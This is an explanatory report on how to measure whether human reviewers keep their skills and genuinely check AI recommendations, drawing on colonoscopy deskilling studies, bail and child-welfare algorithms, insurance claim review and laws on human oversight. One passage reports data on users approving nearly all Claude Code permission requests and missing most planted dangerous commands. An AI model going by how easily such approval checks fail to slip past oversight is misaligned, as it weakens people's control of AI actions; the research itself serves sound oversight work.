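| Centre | Before the AI | After, without the AI | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% | 21.0% | −8.4 |
| 2 | 21.7% | 20.9% | −0.8 |
| 3 | 39.7% | 27.6% | −12.1 |
| 4 | 22.9% | 19.0% | −3.8 |

Rates fell furthest at the two centres where they had been highest. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. Five female doctors performed about a quarter of the examinations but account for about two thirds of the total fall. There is no obvious reason why AI should affect women more, so the result seems to depend heavily on a few people.

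The main test treats all 1,443 examinations as independent, although 19 doctors performed them. The researchers' regression partly addresses this by allowing for differences between doctors, and the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower after the AI's introduction. A much stricter calculation, which treats each centre's change as a single observation, gives an average fall of 6.3 points, with a 95% interval from a fall of 14 to a rise of nearly 2. The study had only four centres, too few for this calculation to settle the question.

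The most serious gap is the lack of a comparison group. If doctors at similar centres that never had the AI also found fewer adenomas that winter, something other than AI might have caused most of the fall.

### Replies and later studies

Three of the original researchers called their work "hypothesis-generating" and asked for better trials when they replied to letters to the journal from van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) and other doctors. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) classes the finding among the "signals", which rest on one study or on designs open to other explanations.

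Two larger studies found no general decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. The doctors worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The measure was the share of examinations in which they found a growth of at least 5 mm:

| Doctors | Before the AI | With the AI | After its removal |
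|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

For the experienced doctors, a simple 95% interval for the change from the first phase to the last runs from a fall of about 5 points to a rise of about 3. A lasting six-point loss like the Polish one therefore looks unlikely, though the interval ignores clustering and the two studies counted different growths. The inexperienced doctors are harder to judge because three performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, and all were still gaining experience, which could have hidden a loss.

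Pedersen and colleagues point out that they measured performance after taking the AI away, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. They suggest that the decline in the Polish doctors' performance may have been temporary. A doctor who expects to have the AI back tomorrow might pay less attention today without having lost any ability.

Evidence from Japan fits that suggestion less well. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura and colleagues, 2025) reports three years of results from a centre that installed an AI in half its examination rooms. In the rooms without it, doctors who started with high detection rates kept improving, and the others didn't change significantly. If the doctors also worked in the rooms with the AI, their unaided detection didn't fall despite that exposure. However, ordinary learning over three years could have hidden some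 loss of skill.

The Japanese results also raise doubts about the measure. A letter, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), notes that doctors in the rooms without AI found significantly more large adenomas and more than twice the rate of invasive cancer. The letter suggests that the AI may distract doctors with trivial growths. Nobody had randomised the patients, so those with more serious disease may have ended up in the rooms without AI. But a doctor could maintain her adenoma detection rate and still get worse at finding the most serious growths. An unaided test for assessors has the same weakness if it gives a missed fraud no more weight than a ten-dollar error in a payout.

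The Polish study is a good reason to test for lost skill, but it is poor evidence of how much skill a reviewer will lose. The later studies are some evidence against a large and lasting loss among experienced endoscopists.

### Four explanations and how to separate them

Suppose an insurer's assessors are right on 90% of claims before the AI arrives and on 84% in an unaided test a year later. They may have lost skill. They may also be making less effort, because they now expect a machine to do the checking. The claims may have become harder. Or they may be flustered by an unfamiliar screen with the recommendation missing. Each explanation predicts something different:

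| Cause of the drop | Assessors who never had the AI | If the insurer pays a bonus for accuracy | After several weeks without the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost skill | No similar drop | Little recovery | Gradual recovery |
| Less attention or effort | No similar drop | Quick recovery | Recovery if habits change |
| Harder claims | Similar drop | Little recovery | No recovery |
| Discomfort without the tool | No similar drop | Little recovery | Recovery within a few sessions |

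These patterns would rarely be this distinct, since an assessor can be both rusty and bored. But the insurer can arrange comparisons that rule out some of the causes.

The easiest way to distinguish lost skill from unfamiliarity with the screen is to repeat the unaided session. If scores return to normal by the third session, the assessors probably just needed to get used to the screen. If scores rise slowly over two months, lost skill is more plausible. The claims in each session must be equally difficult, and no assessor should see the same claim twice. Repeated sessions also give assessors practice, which restores some of the skill whose loss the test is meant to detect.

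A comparison group deals with changes in the claims and in the workload. The method is called *difference-in-differences*:

effect = (change among AI users) − (change in the comparison group)

If the AI users fall from 90% to 84% while a similar department without the AI falls from 90% to 87%, the estimated effect is −3 points rather than −6. This estimate assumes that both departments would have changed by the same amount without the AI, which is more credible if the insurer chose at random which department got the AI first.

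The US Veterans Health Administration gave an AI colonoscopy tool to 42 randomly chosen facilities and compared them with 97 others, according to GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*. Adenoma detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at facilities with the AI and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at the others, a difference in change of 4.9 percentage points. This measures the effect of having the AI available, not doctors' unaided skill. Jason Dominitz, the study's first author, still regards deskilling as an open question. The same design could answer it if doctors at both groups of facilities were also tested without the AI.

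*Randomised withdrawal* is for organisations that already use the AI everywhere. The insurer takes the AI away from a randomly chosen half of its assessors for eight weeks, and tests everyone unaided at the start, after a few days and at the end. Suppose both groups start at 84%. If the group without the AI is back at 90% within days, skill was probably not the problem. If it takes the full eight weeks, the assessors were probably relearning something. If neither group improves, the insurer can't tell whether the assessors have permanently lost skill or the claims have become harder, unless it has old test results on comparable claims. It should also have somebody recheck the claims that assessors decide without the AI, so that customers aren't harmed by mistakes.

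Budzyń and colleagues ask for *randomised crossover trials*. Half the assessors would work with the AI for three months and then without it, and the other half would do the reverse. Between the two periods, everyone would take a break from the AI and work unaided. Each person is compared with herself, so the trial needs fewer people. But crossover trials assume the first period's effect has worn off by the start of the second, and a lost skill may not come back during the break. The researchers should therefore test everyone at the start and end of the break. If the group that started with the AI hasn't caught up by the end of the break, only the first period gives a fair comparison. The Norwegian study had neither a random order nor a comparison group, so it can't fully separate the AI's effect from changes over time.

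### A loss too quick to be forgetting

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tried to measure effort separately. In their first experiment, people solved fraction problems, some with an AI that gave the answer on request. After 12 problems, the researchers removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three more to do alone. Participants could skip any problem, and there was no penalty for a wrong answer, so the researchers treated skipping as a sign of giving up.

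On the last three problems, people who had used the AI solved 57% and skipped 20%, while people who had not solved 74% and skipped 11%. However, the researchers had excluded people who did badly in the first part, and the AI would have helped weak participants avoid exclusion. A second experiment, with 585 people in the analysis, excluded those whose results on an earlier test showed they could not do fractions. The AI group then solved 71% and the others 77%, a smaller but still significant difference. The difference in skipping (10% against 7%) was no longer significant.

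The participants who used the AI would not have forgotten fractions in a quarter of an hour. They had less practice during the session, may have lost patience, and had just lost access to the AI. Skipping accounts for some of the gap but not all. On the problems they attempted in the second experiment, participants who had used the AI got about 79% right and the others about 83%, although this comparison is imperfect because people tend to skip what they find hard.

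If an insurer switched off the AI one morning and tested its assessors that afternoon, it could see a similar drop and blame it on a year of deskilling. The insurer could add a "can't decide" button to the test to count how often assessors give up, and could pay them for correct answers, which Liu and colleagues did not do.

### Losing a skill and never acquiring it

Deskilling is the loss of an ability a person once had. In their reply, the Polish researchers cite a 2016 study of airline pilots by Haslbeck and Hoermann as evidence that too much automation diminishes manual flying skills. This is consistent with Bainbridge's account of control-room operators. But flying by hand depends on timing and coordination far more than reading an insurance policy does, so the decline in pilots' skills is a poor guide to how quickly an assessor's would decline.

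Newcomers can instead fail to develop essential skills, a problem that *Deskilling dilemma* (El Tarhouny and Farghaly, 2026) calls "never-skilling". A before-and-after test can miss it completely. Suppose a trainee's unaided accuracy rises from 60% to 75% in her first year with the AI, but would have reached 85% without it. The test would show her 15-point improvement but not the 10-point shortfall. To detect the shortfall, the insurer has to compare her with trainees chosen, ideally at random, to learn without the AI.

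Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran this kind of experiment for Anthropic with 52 programmers. Each had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library that was new to them. Half had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on finding errors, reading code and understanding the concepts. The researchers left out questions on writing code because anyone can look up a forgotten command.

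Programmers who had used the AI averaged 50% on the quiz, and those who hadn't averaged 67%. The AI users finished about two minutes sooner, though that difference could have been due to chance. The gap in scores was widest on finding errors, the skill that a reviewer of machine-written code needs most. Programmers without the AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them, which may be how they learned.

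How people used the AI also seemed to matter. Anthropic reports that the four who handed over the whole job averaged 39% on the quiz, while the seven who asked only about concepts averaged 65%, about the same as people without AI. These groups are tiny, and people chose their own way of working. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) criticises several such experiments for randomising access to AI but not how people use it. The quiz also came straight after the tasks, so it measured what people had picked up in half an hour rather than what they would learn in a year on the job.

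### The case that AI improves unaided skill

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) found the opposite. In the experiment, 211 students had up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. On a test afterwards without AI, students who had been allowed to use it for the essay task scored 63.5%, compared with 56.3% for the others. A week later, the first group still led by 53.9% to 50.0%.

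The students' results may differ from the programmers' because the AI replaced different work. Students with AI spent less time writing and more time reading and searching, and most used the AI to explain things. The researchers had told them that learning the topic was their main task, and paid them partly on results. Shen and Tamkin warned their programmers about the quiz but told them to finish as fast as they could. A claims department with a daily target is closer to the programmers' experiment, so there is reason to worry about its trainees. The few students who had the AI write for them lost their advantage within a week, though this comparison again depends on how people chose to use the AI.

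Experience may matter as well. Contractor and Reyes cite a 2026 experiment by Autor and colleagues in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones. Someone who already knows what a good draft looks like can learn from the AI's version, while a beginner may only copy it. Productivity usually follows the opposite pattern, with the least experienced often gaining most from AI. The result for junior lawyers isn't a rule, though, since the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* describes a randomised trial in which law students who used AI early in a piece of work did better later without it.

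The AI could help an assessor learn if it pointed out clauses she had overlooked and she later found out whether the AI was right. A bare recommendation to pay or refuse teaches her much less, and if she never learns how the claim turned out, she may pick up the AI's mistakes along with its knowledge.

### When a reviewer still needs the skill

A decline in unaided ability isn't always a problem. Van de Sande and colleagues argue that doctors who use AI may shift their attention from watching every frame to exposing the whole bowel and deciding which growths matter. They call this "skill reallocation" and compare it to the effect of calculators. On this view, the decline is dangerous only if people lose abilities they still need when the automation is missing or misleading.

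That is a sensible test, and its result depends on the skill. An assessor can safely forget how to work out a ten-year-old kitchen's depreciation by hand if a simple program can check the sum, but she still needs to be able to tell storm damage from wear if the AI sometimes confuses them and nobody else looks. The more a skill helps her find the AI's errors, the less sense it makes to lose it. Old skills can also lose their value because the categories have changed, as Germenis argues about medicine, and an old test would then measure the wrong thing.

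For most offices, the AI errors that reviewers miss are a bigger concern than the mistakes they make when the system breaks down, although people often cite breakdowns as the reason to maintain unaided skill. Suppose an assessor handles 10,000 claims a year, about 40 each working day, and her unaided accuracy has fallen by six percentage points. If the AI is out of action for five days, she makes about 12 more wrong decisions than she would have before. If the AI is wrong on 5% of claims for the rest of the year and her catch rate has also fallen by six percentage points, she misses about 30 more of its errors.

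We don't know whether assessors catch fewer of the AI's errors as their unaided accuracy falls. An insurer could find out by giving the same assessors an unaided test and a test with the AI switched on and errors planted. If those who do badly alone catch as many errors as the others, the skill they have lost may not matter for reviewing. If they catch fewer, the insurer has a good reason to pay for regular days without the AI, which van de Sande and colleagues recommend for doctors. The insurer also needs assessors who can judge claims unaided, because they have to write the answer key, and it can't recruit them from people who have only ever worked with the AI.

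## What records of deployed systems can show

Planted errors and unaided tests cost money and interrupt the work. An insurer's software already logs what each assessor does with each claim, and courts, hospitals and government agencies keep similar records. These records cover years of decisions made outside experiments. But nobody designed them to measure competence, and most of the figures have at least two explanations.

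| Record | What it may reveal | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Few overrides | A reviewer who accepts everything | An AI that is rarely wrong |
| Very short review times | Decisions made without reading the file | Simple cases |
| Many edits to the AI's drafts | Errors corrected | Changes of style |
| Few appeals | Decisions that customers think are right | Customers who don't know how to appeal, or give up |
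| Good later outcomes | Sound decisions | Easy cases, or outcomes that nobody checked |

The number of words an assessor changes can be a misleading measure of an edit's importance. Rewriting the opening of an AI-drafted letter might change 30 words without affecting the claim, whereas replacing "repair" with "replace" might change the payout by thousands of dollars. The insurer should therefore log changes to the decision, the amount and the wording separately.

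### Telling a good AI from an inattentive reviewer

Suppose an assessor changes ten of every 1,000 AI recommendations, an override rate of 1%, and eight of those changes are correct. If the AI made 10 errors in the 1,000, she caught 80% of them and is doing her job well. If it made 100, she caught 8%. Her override rate is the same in both cases, so it doesn't show what share of the AI's errors she catches.

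The insurer can find out most quickly by rechecking claims she approved. Two errors remain among her 990 approvals with the good AI, and 92 remain with the poor one. In a random sample of 200 approvals, the insurer would expect to find no errors or perhaps one with the good AI, and about 19 with the poor one. The people who recheck the claims must not see the AI's answer.

A change in the AI can also help show how competent reviewers are, because an attentive reviewer should override more of its recommendations if they get worse. *Risk Assessment as Policy*, a study of US immigration detention, describes a tool that stopped recommending release in June 2017. The tool then recommended detention much more often, so it must have done so for many people it would previously have recommended releasing. Yet officers became only slightly more likely to override these recommendations, and supervisors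 overruled more of the officers' decisions to release. This looks like deference, although staff may have taken the change as a new policy they were expected to follow.

Recorded discussions give some idea of reviewers' reasons. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts of caseworkers talking about their cases. The caseworkers disregarded middling scores and paid attention to very high or low ones. When they departed from a score, they said the algorithm relied too much on historical data and particular risk factors. They may have decided first and found the explanation afterwards, but they had at least considered why the score might be wrong, which an override log would not show.

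### Three cases of near-universal approval

In March 2023, the non-profit newsroom ProPublica reported on a system at Cigna, a US health insurer, that let doctors reject claims on medical grounds without opening the patient's file. Over two months in 2022, doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One medical director rejected roughly 60,000 claims in a month. A former Cigna doctor quoted in Becker's *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them* says it took ten seconds to submit 50 at a time.

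Nobody can review a medical file in 1.2 seconds, so these times are strong evidence that the doctors were not exercising judgement on each case. The rejections may still have been correct, because the software could have applied a sound rule.

Appeals would be a poor measure of how many rejections were wrong, because few customers appeal. OPB, a US public broadcaster, cites federal data showing that insurers issued more than 49 million denials in 2021 and customers appealed about 0.2% of them. At that rate, 300,000 rejections would lead to about 600 appeals. Even if all of them succeeded, they would identify errors in only 0.2% of the rejections. The Hospitalist reports that two Cigna members later sued the company in California, alleging that it had failed to review claims thoroughly and fairly. Cigna denies using the system to cut costs at patients' expense.

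Spain's VioGén, which police have used since 2007, scores the risk that a domestic violence victim will be abused again. Officers can change the score, which helps determine how much protection the victim gets. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024), a reprint of a New York Times investigation, cites officials who said police accept the score about 95% of the time. The figure is at least ten years old, since reframe[Tech], a German project on algorithms, attributes it to a 2014 study.

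About 8% of women whom Spain's VioGén system placed at negligible risk, and 14% of those at low risk, reported further harm. A judicial review of 98 killings of women the system had assessed found that 55 of them had been scored as negligible or low risk. Mistakes can therefore be fatal, but the system's miss rate can't be calculated from these killings alone, because it also depends on how many women received each score. The review also doesn't show how well the officers judged. To measure that, Spain would need to compare women whose scores officers raised with similar women whose scores they left unchanged. Even this would be difficult, because if an officer raises a score and the woman comes to no harm, the extra protection may be the reason.

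The 95% figure describes the system Spain used before it introduced VioGén 2 in January 2025. According to Spain in English (2025), the new system removed the "no risk" category and requires police to enter more detailed information. Agreement could rise even if officers' judgment stayed the same, because those who would have raised a score from "no risk" to "low" no longer need to.

The third case has the missing information. Claude Code, the programming agent the 50 analysts used, normally asked for permission before running a command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from early 2026, says users accepted 93% of these requests. By August, they accepted 97% but rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

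The rise from 93% to 97% could mean that users were paying less attention or that the agent had become safer. The requests may also have changed, because many users had turned off permission prompts for some commands. A quarter of interactive sessions began with all permission checks switched off.

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89.0%). The testers caught six of the 116 that the check missed, so adding their review would have raised the share caught to only 89.6%.

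The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in showing that people can safely approve less. But the testers caught 13.6% of the obvious dangers, which makes it hard to interpret 97% approval as mostly careful review. They caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The decline is consistent with approval fatigue, though the testers who had long sessions may have differed from the rest.

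Anthropic made the automated check the default for individual and team users of Claude Code in August 2026, and in October announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. It still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. As fewer users approve each action, the approval rate will be based on a smaller and less typical group.

### A fault in Allegheny County's risk scores

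A faulty AI in real use can create something like a test with planted errors. In August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave its child-welfare hotline staff a tool that scored each report of possible abuse or neglect from 1 to 20. Workers used the score, the phone call and the family's records to decide whether to investigate. If the score for the predicted risk of a child's removal from home was 18 or more, the tool flagged the report, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation.

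The county later discovered that faulty database queries had returned zeros for some of the information used to calculate the scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores workers had seen with the scores they should have seen. If workers had followed the tool blindly, they would have investigated reports with the same displayed score equally often, whether or not that score was correct.

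Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low, but only about 30% of the others. They seem to have chosen well, since more than half of the investigated families whose scores were too low went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the other investigated families in that range.

Workers were less clearly successful when scores were too high. They still investigated 57% of reports flagged by mistake, compared with 66% of all flagged reports. For most other scores, they investigated overestimated reports about as often as correctly scored ones.

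In a later paper with the same main title, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) analysed 10,946 reports from after the tool's introduction and drew more cautious conclusions. The errors in the scores were not random, because other information about a case partly predicted their size. Reports with scores that were too low may therefore have been riskier than even the corrected scores indicated. Only 41 reports were mistakenly flagged, too few to measure automation bias, but there was weak evidence that these flags led workers to investigate families who did not need it.

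The workers' decisions were at least partly independent of the score, but they may have decided from the call and the records without realising that the score was wrong. Many participants in the heart-sound trial similarly corrected recommendations without reporting that the AI had failed. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that workers might have spotted the fault if the tool had displayed the information it used. They also point out that the workers had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. It is unclear whether people who learned the job with the tool would do as well.

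The county has since changed its software to preselect an answer. According to *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024), by the county's human services department, the default is to investigate high-risk reports and not to investigate low-risk reports about children aged seven or older. Supervisors can override these defaults and regularly do, but their override rate is not comparable with one from 2017, when the software had no defaults.

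### Judges who override bail algorithms

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied reviewers who often disagreed with an algorithm. Their data cover 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large US city between October 2016 and March 2020. The judges usually decided before the hearing, using a report that contained the algorithm's risk scores, its recommendation to release or detain, and details of the case. They overrode 18% of recommendations. They detained 12% of the defendants whom the algorithm recommended releasing and released 54% of those it recommended detaining.

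By law, the judges could consider only the risk that a defendant would miss a court date or be arrested again, so their decisions have a clear measure of success. But that measure is available only for released defendants, which is the selective-labels problem again.

Angelova and colleagues compare each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge releases 80% of defendants, the algorithm would release the 80% with the lowest risk scores. The comparison then depends only on which defendants are released, so a strict judge gains no advantage from releasing fewer. The comparison is difficult because judges detained some of the people the algorithm would have released.

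The court's shift system solves most of this problem. Which judge hears a case depends on the time of arrest, so judges on comparable shifts see similar defendants. Suppose that, among defendants with low scores, judges who release 80% see 12% of them miss court or get arrested, and judges who release 90% see 13.5%. Extending that line to a judge who releases everyone gives 15%, an estimate of how all the low-score defendants would have behaved. Repeating this for each score cut-off gives the algorithm's expected result at every release rate. (These numbers are invented. The real judges released 83% of defendants overall.)

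On this measure, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have done alone, and 10% did better. Nearly 70% made overrides no better than random. On average, the judges' decisions raised the rate of missed court dates and arrests by 2.4 percentage points. Without the near-random assignment of cases, the records would have shown only that between 0% and 98% of judges did worse than the algorithm.

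More skilled and less skilled judges overrode the algorithm at similar rates, at similar risk scores, and for defendants who looked similar on the facts the algorithm used. An administrator with only the override log could not have distinguished the two groups. The groups seem to differ in how they used information the algorithm lacked. Less skilled judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, and they detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. In a survey, the skilled judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and financial resources.

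The results depend on extending the line correctly and on the judges pursuing only the aim the law allows. The results are similar when missed court dates and new arrests are analyzed separately, which makes it less likely that the weaker judges cared about something else. The study doesn't show that the algorithm made judges worse, because it doesn't compare them with judges who had no algorithm. Judges had about 610 cases each on average, but the estimates for individual judges were mostly too imprecise to show who was skilled.

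### Using chance to make routine records more informative

An insurer can randomly assign claims to assessors at almost no cost. Differences between assessors in reopened claims or upheld complaints would then come from the assessors or from chance, not from the kinds of claims each received. This works only if assessors cannot swap claims or pick easy ones from the queue. Even with random assignment, each assessor may handle too few claims for a precise comparison. If an assessor handles 600 claims and 4% turn out to be wrong, the margin of error is about 1.6 percentage points either way, so the insurer should be slow to rank individuals.

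The insurer can also hide the AI's output on a random share of claims to see how often assessors make the recommended decision anyway. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in the courts, cites a trial in which judges followed algorithmic recommendations 70% of the time, a figure that is hard to interpret without such a comparison. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), which randomised whether a judge received risk scores, found that the scores had little overall effect on the judge's decisions.

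A log of how often reviewers agree with a tool can also make a useful tool seem useless. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) randomised access to a risk score for 4,681 reports to a child-protection agency. Teams of about five social workers could consult the score for some families but not for others. They investigated about the same share of families either way, and did not investigate more of the high-scoring children when they had the score. But hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower among the children whose scores the teams could see.

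Grimon and Mills think the score saved workers from searching for a family's history, which left them more time to consider how the new allegation fitted that history. Their outcome measure is also unusually good because hospitals record injuries whether or not anyone has investigated the family. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, by Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, reports another randomised trial, in which supervisors did respond directly to the scores. Supervisors with access to the scores arranged more services and foster placements for the children at highest predicted risk, and later maltreatment reports fell.

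Random hiding helps even when the insurer learns only some outcomes. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) uses it to deal with selective labels in bail cases. The same reasoning works for fraud, which an insurer confirms only in the claims it investigates. Suppose a coin toss decides which claims come with the AI's recommendation, and assessors choose which to investigate:

| Per 1,000 claims | Investigated | Fraud found | Honest claims investigated |
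|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation hidden | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| Recommendation shown | 80 | 30 | 50 |

Nobody knows how many claims were fraudulent. But because of the coin toss, both groups should contain about the same number of fraudulent claims, so assessors who saw the recommendation missed about 10 fewer of them. They also investigated 30 fewer honest customers. Altogether, they made about 40 fewer mistakes per 1,000 claims. This assumes that an investigation reliably shows whether a claim is fraudulent.

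Sometimes a technical limitation hides the output by accident. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, studied a US county whose software could display a child-protection risk score in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. In about 130,000 records from 2020 to 2023, access to the score reduced investigations of low-risk reports. The effect was small and faded over time, so an agency that looked only at the first few months would have overestimated the tool's lasting influence.

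An insurer that plans to give the AI to every office can introduce it in stages, in random order, and compare the offices that have started with those still waiting, as in the difference-in-differences method. It needs to collect this evidence during the rollout, because afterwards every office will have the AI. Later, it can compare assessors who have used the AI for twelve months with others who have used it for three, on claims from the same week. If the first group's approved claims contain more of the AI's errors, long use may be making people less careful.

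### What happens when overrides become a target

An insurer worried about careless approval might require assessors to change at least 5% of the AI's recommendations. An assessor who never opens a file could comply by adding two dollars to 50 payouts in every 1,000. This would cost the insurer 100 dollars, no customer would complain, and she would appear to be reviewing her claims. If the AI is wrong on 2% of claims, a conscientious assessor who corrects every error would still have to change at least 30 correct recommendations in every 1,000 to reach the target.

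There is little direct evidence on override targets, but reviewers do change how often they follow an algorithm for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election followed recommendations to detain high-risk defendants much more often just before the vote, then returned to normal afterwards. The rate at which defendants missed court or were arrested hardly changed, so the extra compliance did not noticeably improve the decisions.

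A recommendation can also reduce the blame a person risks by following it. Bail judges in Kentucky already saw risk scores when, in June 2011, they began to receive recommendations in cases below a certain score, according to Plausibly Exogenous' newsletter *Algorithmic Help* (2023). Albright found in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* that lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases. Because the judges already had the scores, new information about risk is unlikely to explain the increase. Albright's explanation is that recommendations change how much judges risk by making certain decisions. A judge who releases someone on an algorithm's advice may expect less blame if the release goes wrong. Similarly, an assessor who expects trouble for disagreeing with the AI may approve claims she doubts.

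An insurer can look for pointless changes in its records. They will often be very small, cluster at the end of the month, or bring an assessor's rate of changes to just above the target every time. A better check is to mix some of the claims she changed with some she approved and have a senior colleague decide them from the file, without seeing her answer or the AI's. If she was correcting real errors, the colleague's answers on the changed claims should match hers more often than the AI's. The colleague's answers on the approved claims show how many errors she let through, even if she made many two-dollar changes to other claims.

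## Legal requirements for human review and an audit that tests them

An insurer that has a colleague blindly recheck both changed and approved claims does more than most laws on human review require. These laws specify who may review a decision, what power the reviewer must have and what she must look at, but none of those described here sets the share of the AI's errors she must catch.

### What the law asks of a reviewer

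Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that build high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

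These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that came into force six days earlier postponed them, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in Annex III of the Act, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains. Annex III includes recruitment, credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance, but not household claims, so these rules probably wouldn't cover the claims assessor.

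Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, may apply even when a person reviews an automated decision. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, with exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that the law authorises. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice applied the article to SCHUFA, a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay a loan. SCHUFA argued that the lender made the decision, but the court ruled that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. An insurer therefore can't assume that a person's click exempts a claim from Article 22, though the court gave no figure for how heavily the lender must rely on the score.

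The UK has rewritten its version of Article 22, and a decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces the law, lists five conditions for meaningful involvement in its draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). The reviewer should assess the decision at a point where she can affect it, be able to influence the outcome, have the authority to change it, understand the system's logic and limits, and take the relevant facts into account. She should do this for every decision, not just in occasional spot checks. Under the guidance, denial of insurance can make a decision significant. A statutory code is to follow, and courts will have to take it into account, according to Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026).

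California's rules apply to technology that replaces human decision-making, and businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply. A system falls outside them if a person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision (the definition is quoted in Faegre Drinker's *CPPA Approves Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology, Risk Assessments, Cybersecurity Audits*). The California Privacy Protection Agency deleted "insurance" from its list of significant decisions to make the rules simpler to introduce, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest*. The household claims assessor is therefore probably outside California's rules too.

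### Which requirements an employer can measure

The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) cites a survey of UK organisations that use AI, in which 84% said they check its outputs and 2% reported no oversight. But the ICO found much weaker checking when it examined recruitment. *Meaningful human involvement* describes a manager who had been trained to review every applicant's score, but who read the applications the tool marked green and only glanced at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats her rejections as solely automated.

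An employer can measure some of what these laws require, but it often has only paperwork for the rest:

| Requirement | What the employer can measure | What it can only document |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Unaided accuracy, correction rate and false-alarm rate | Qualifications and courses |
| Awareness of automation bias | Whether she follows wrong recommendations | That somebody told her about it |
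| Considering the relevant facts | Whether she catches errors that only the original file reveals | That she could open the file |
| Real influence on the outcome | How her decisions change when the AI's output is hidden | The written procedure |
| Authority to change the decision | How often supervisors reverse her changes | Her job description |

Authority is the hardest to measure, because an assessor who fears getting into trouble for disagreeing with the AI may never make a change, and then a supervisor has nothing to reverse.

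Some official guidance relies on agreement rates. ADGM, a financial centre in Abu Dhabi, asks firms to track how often reviewers accept the AI's output and why, and to flag those who routinely agree. Flagging is a reasonable way to choose whose work to recheck, but a reviewer may routinely agree only because the AI is usually right.

The legal tests also concern individual decisions, while most of the measurements produce averages. The assessor's correction rate of 60% can't show whether she properly considered a particular customer's claim. It can also hide the pattern that the ICO found, because she might correct 90% of wrong recommendations to pay and 30% of wrong recommendations to refuse. The insurer should therefore report the two rates separately.

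### What a test of working with AI should score

*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, November 2026) applies psychometrics, the theory of psychological and educational testing, to tests that let candidates use an AI. A candidate can pass such a test by pasting the task into the AI and submitting its answer, in which case her score measures the AI's ability rather than her own.

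Peh and colleagues call the success rate of the best such shortcut the item's *AI floor*, c. If F is the chance that a person of a given ability can do the human part of the task, and everyone else takes the shortcut, then

chance of passing = c + (1 − c) × F

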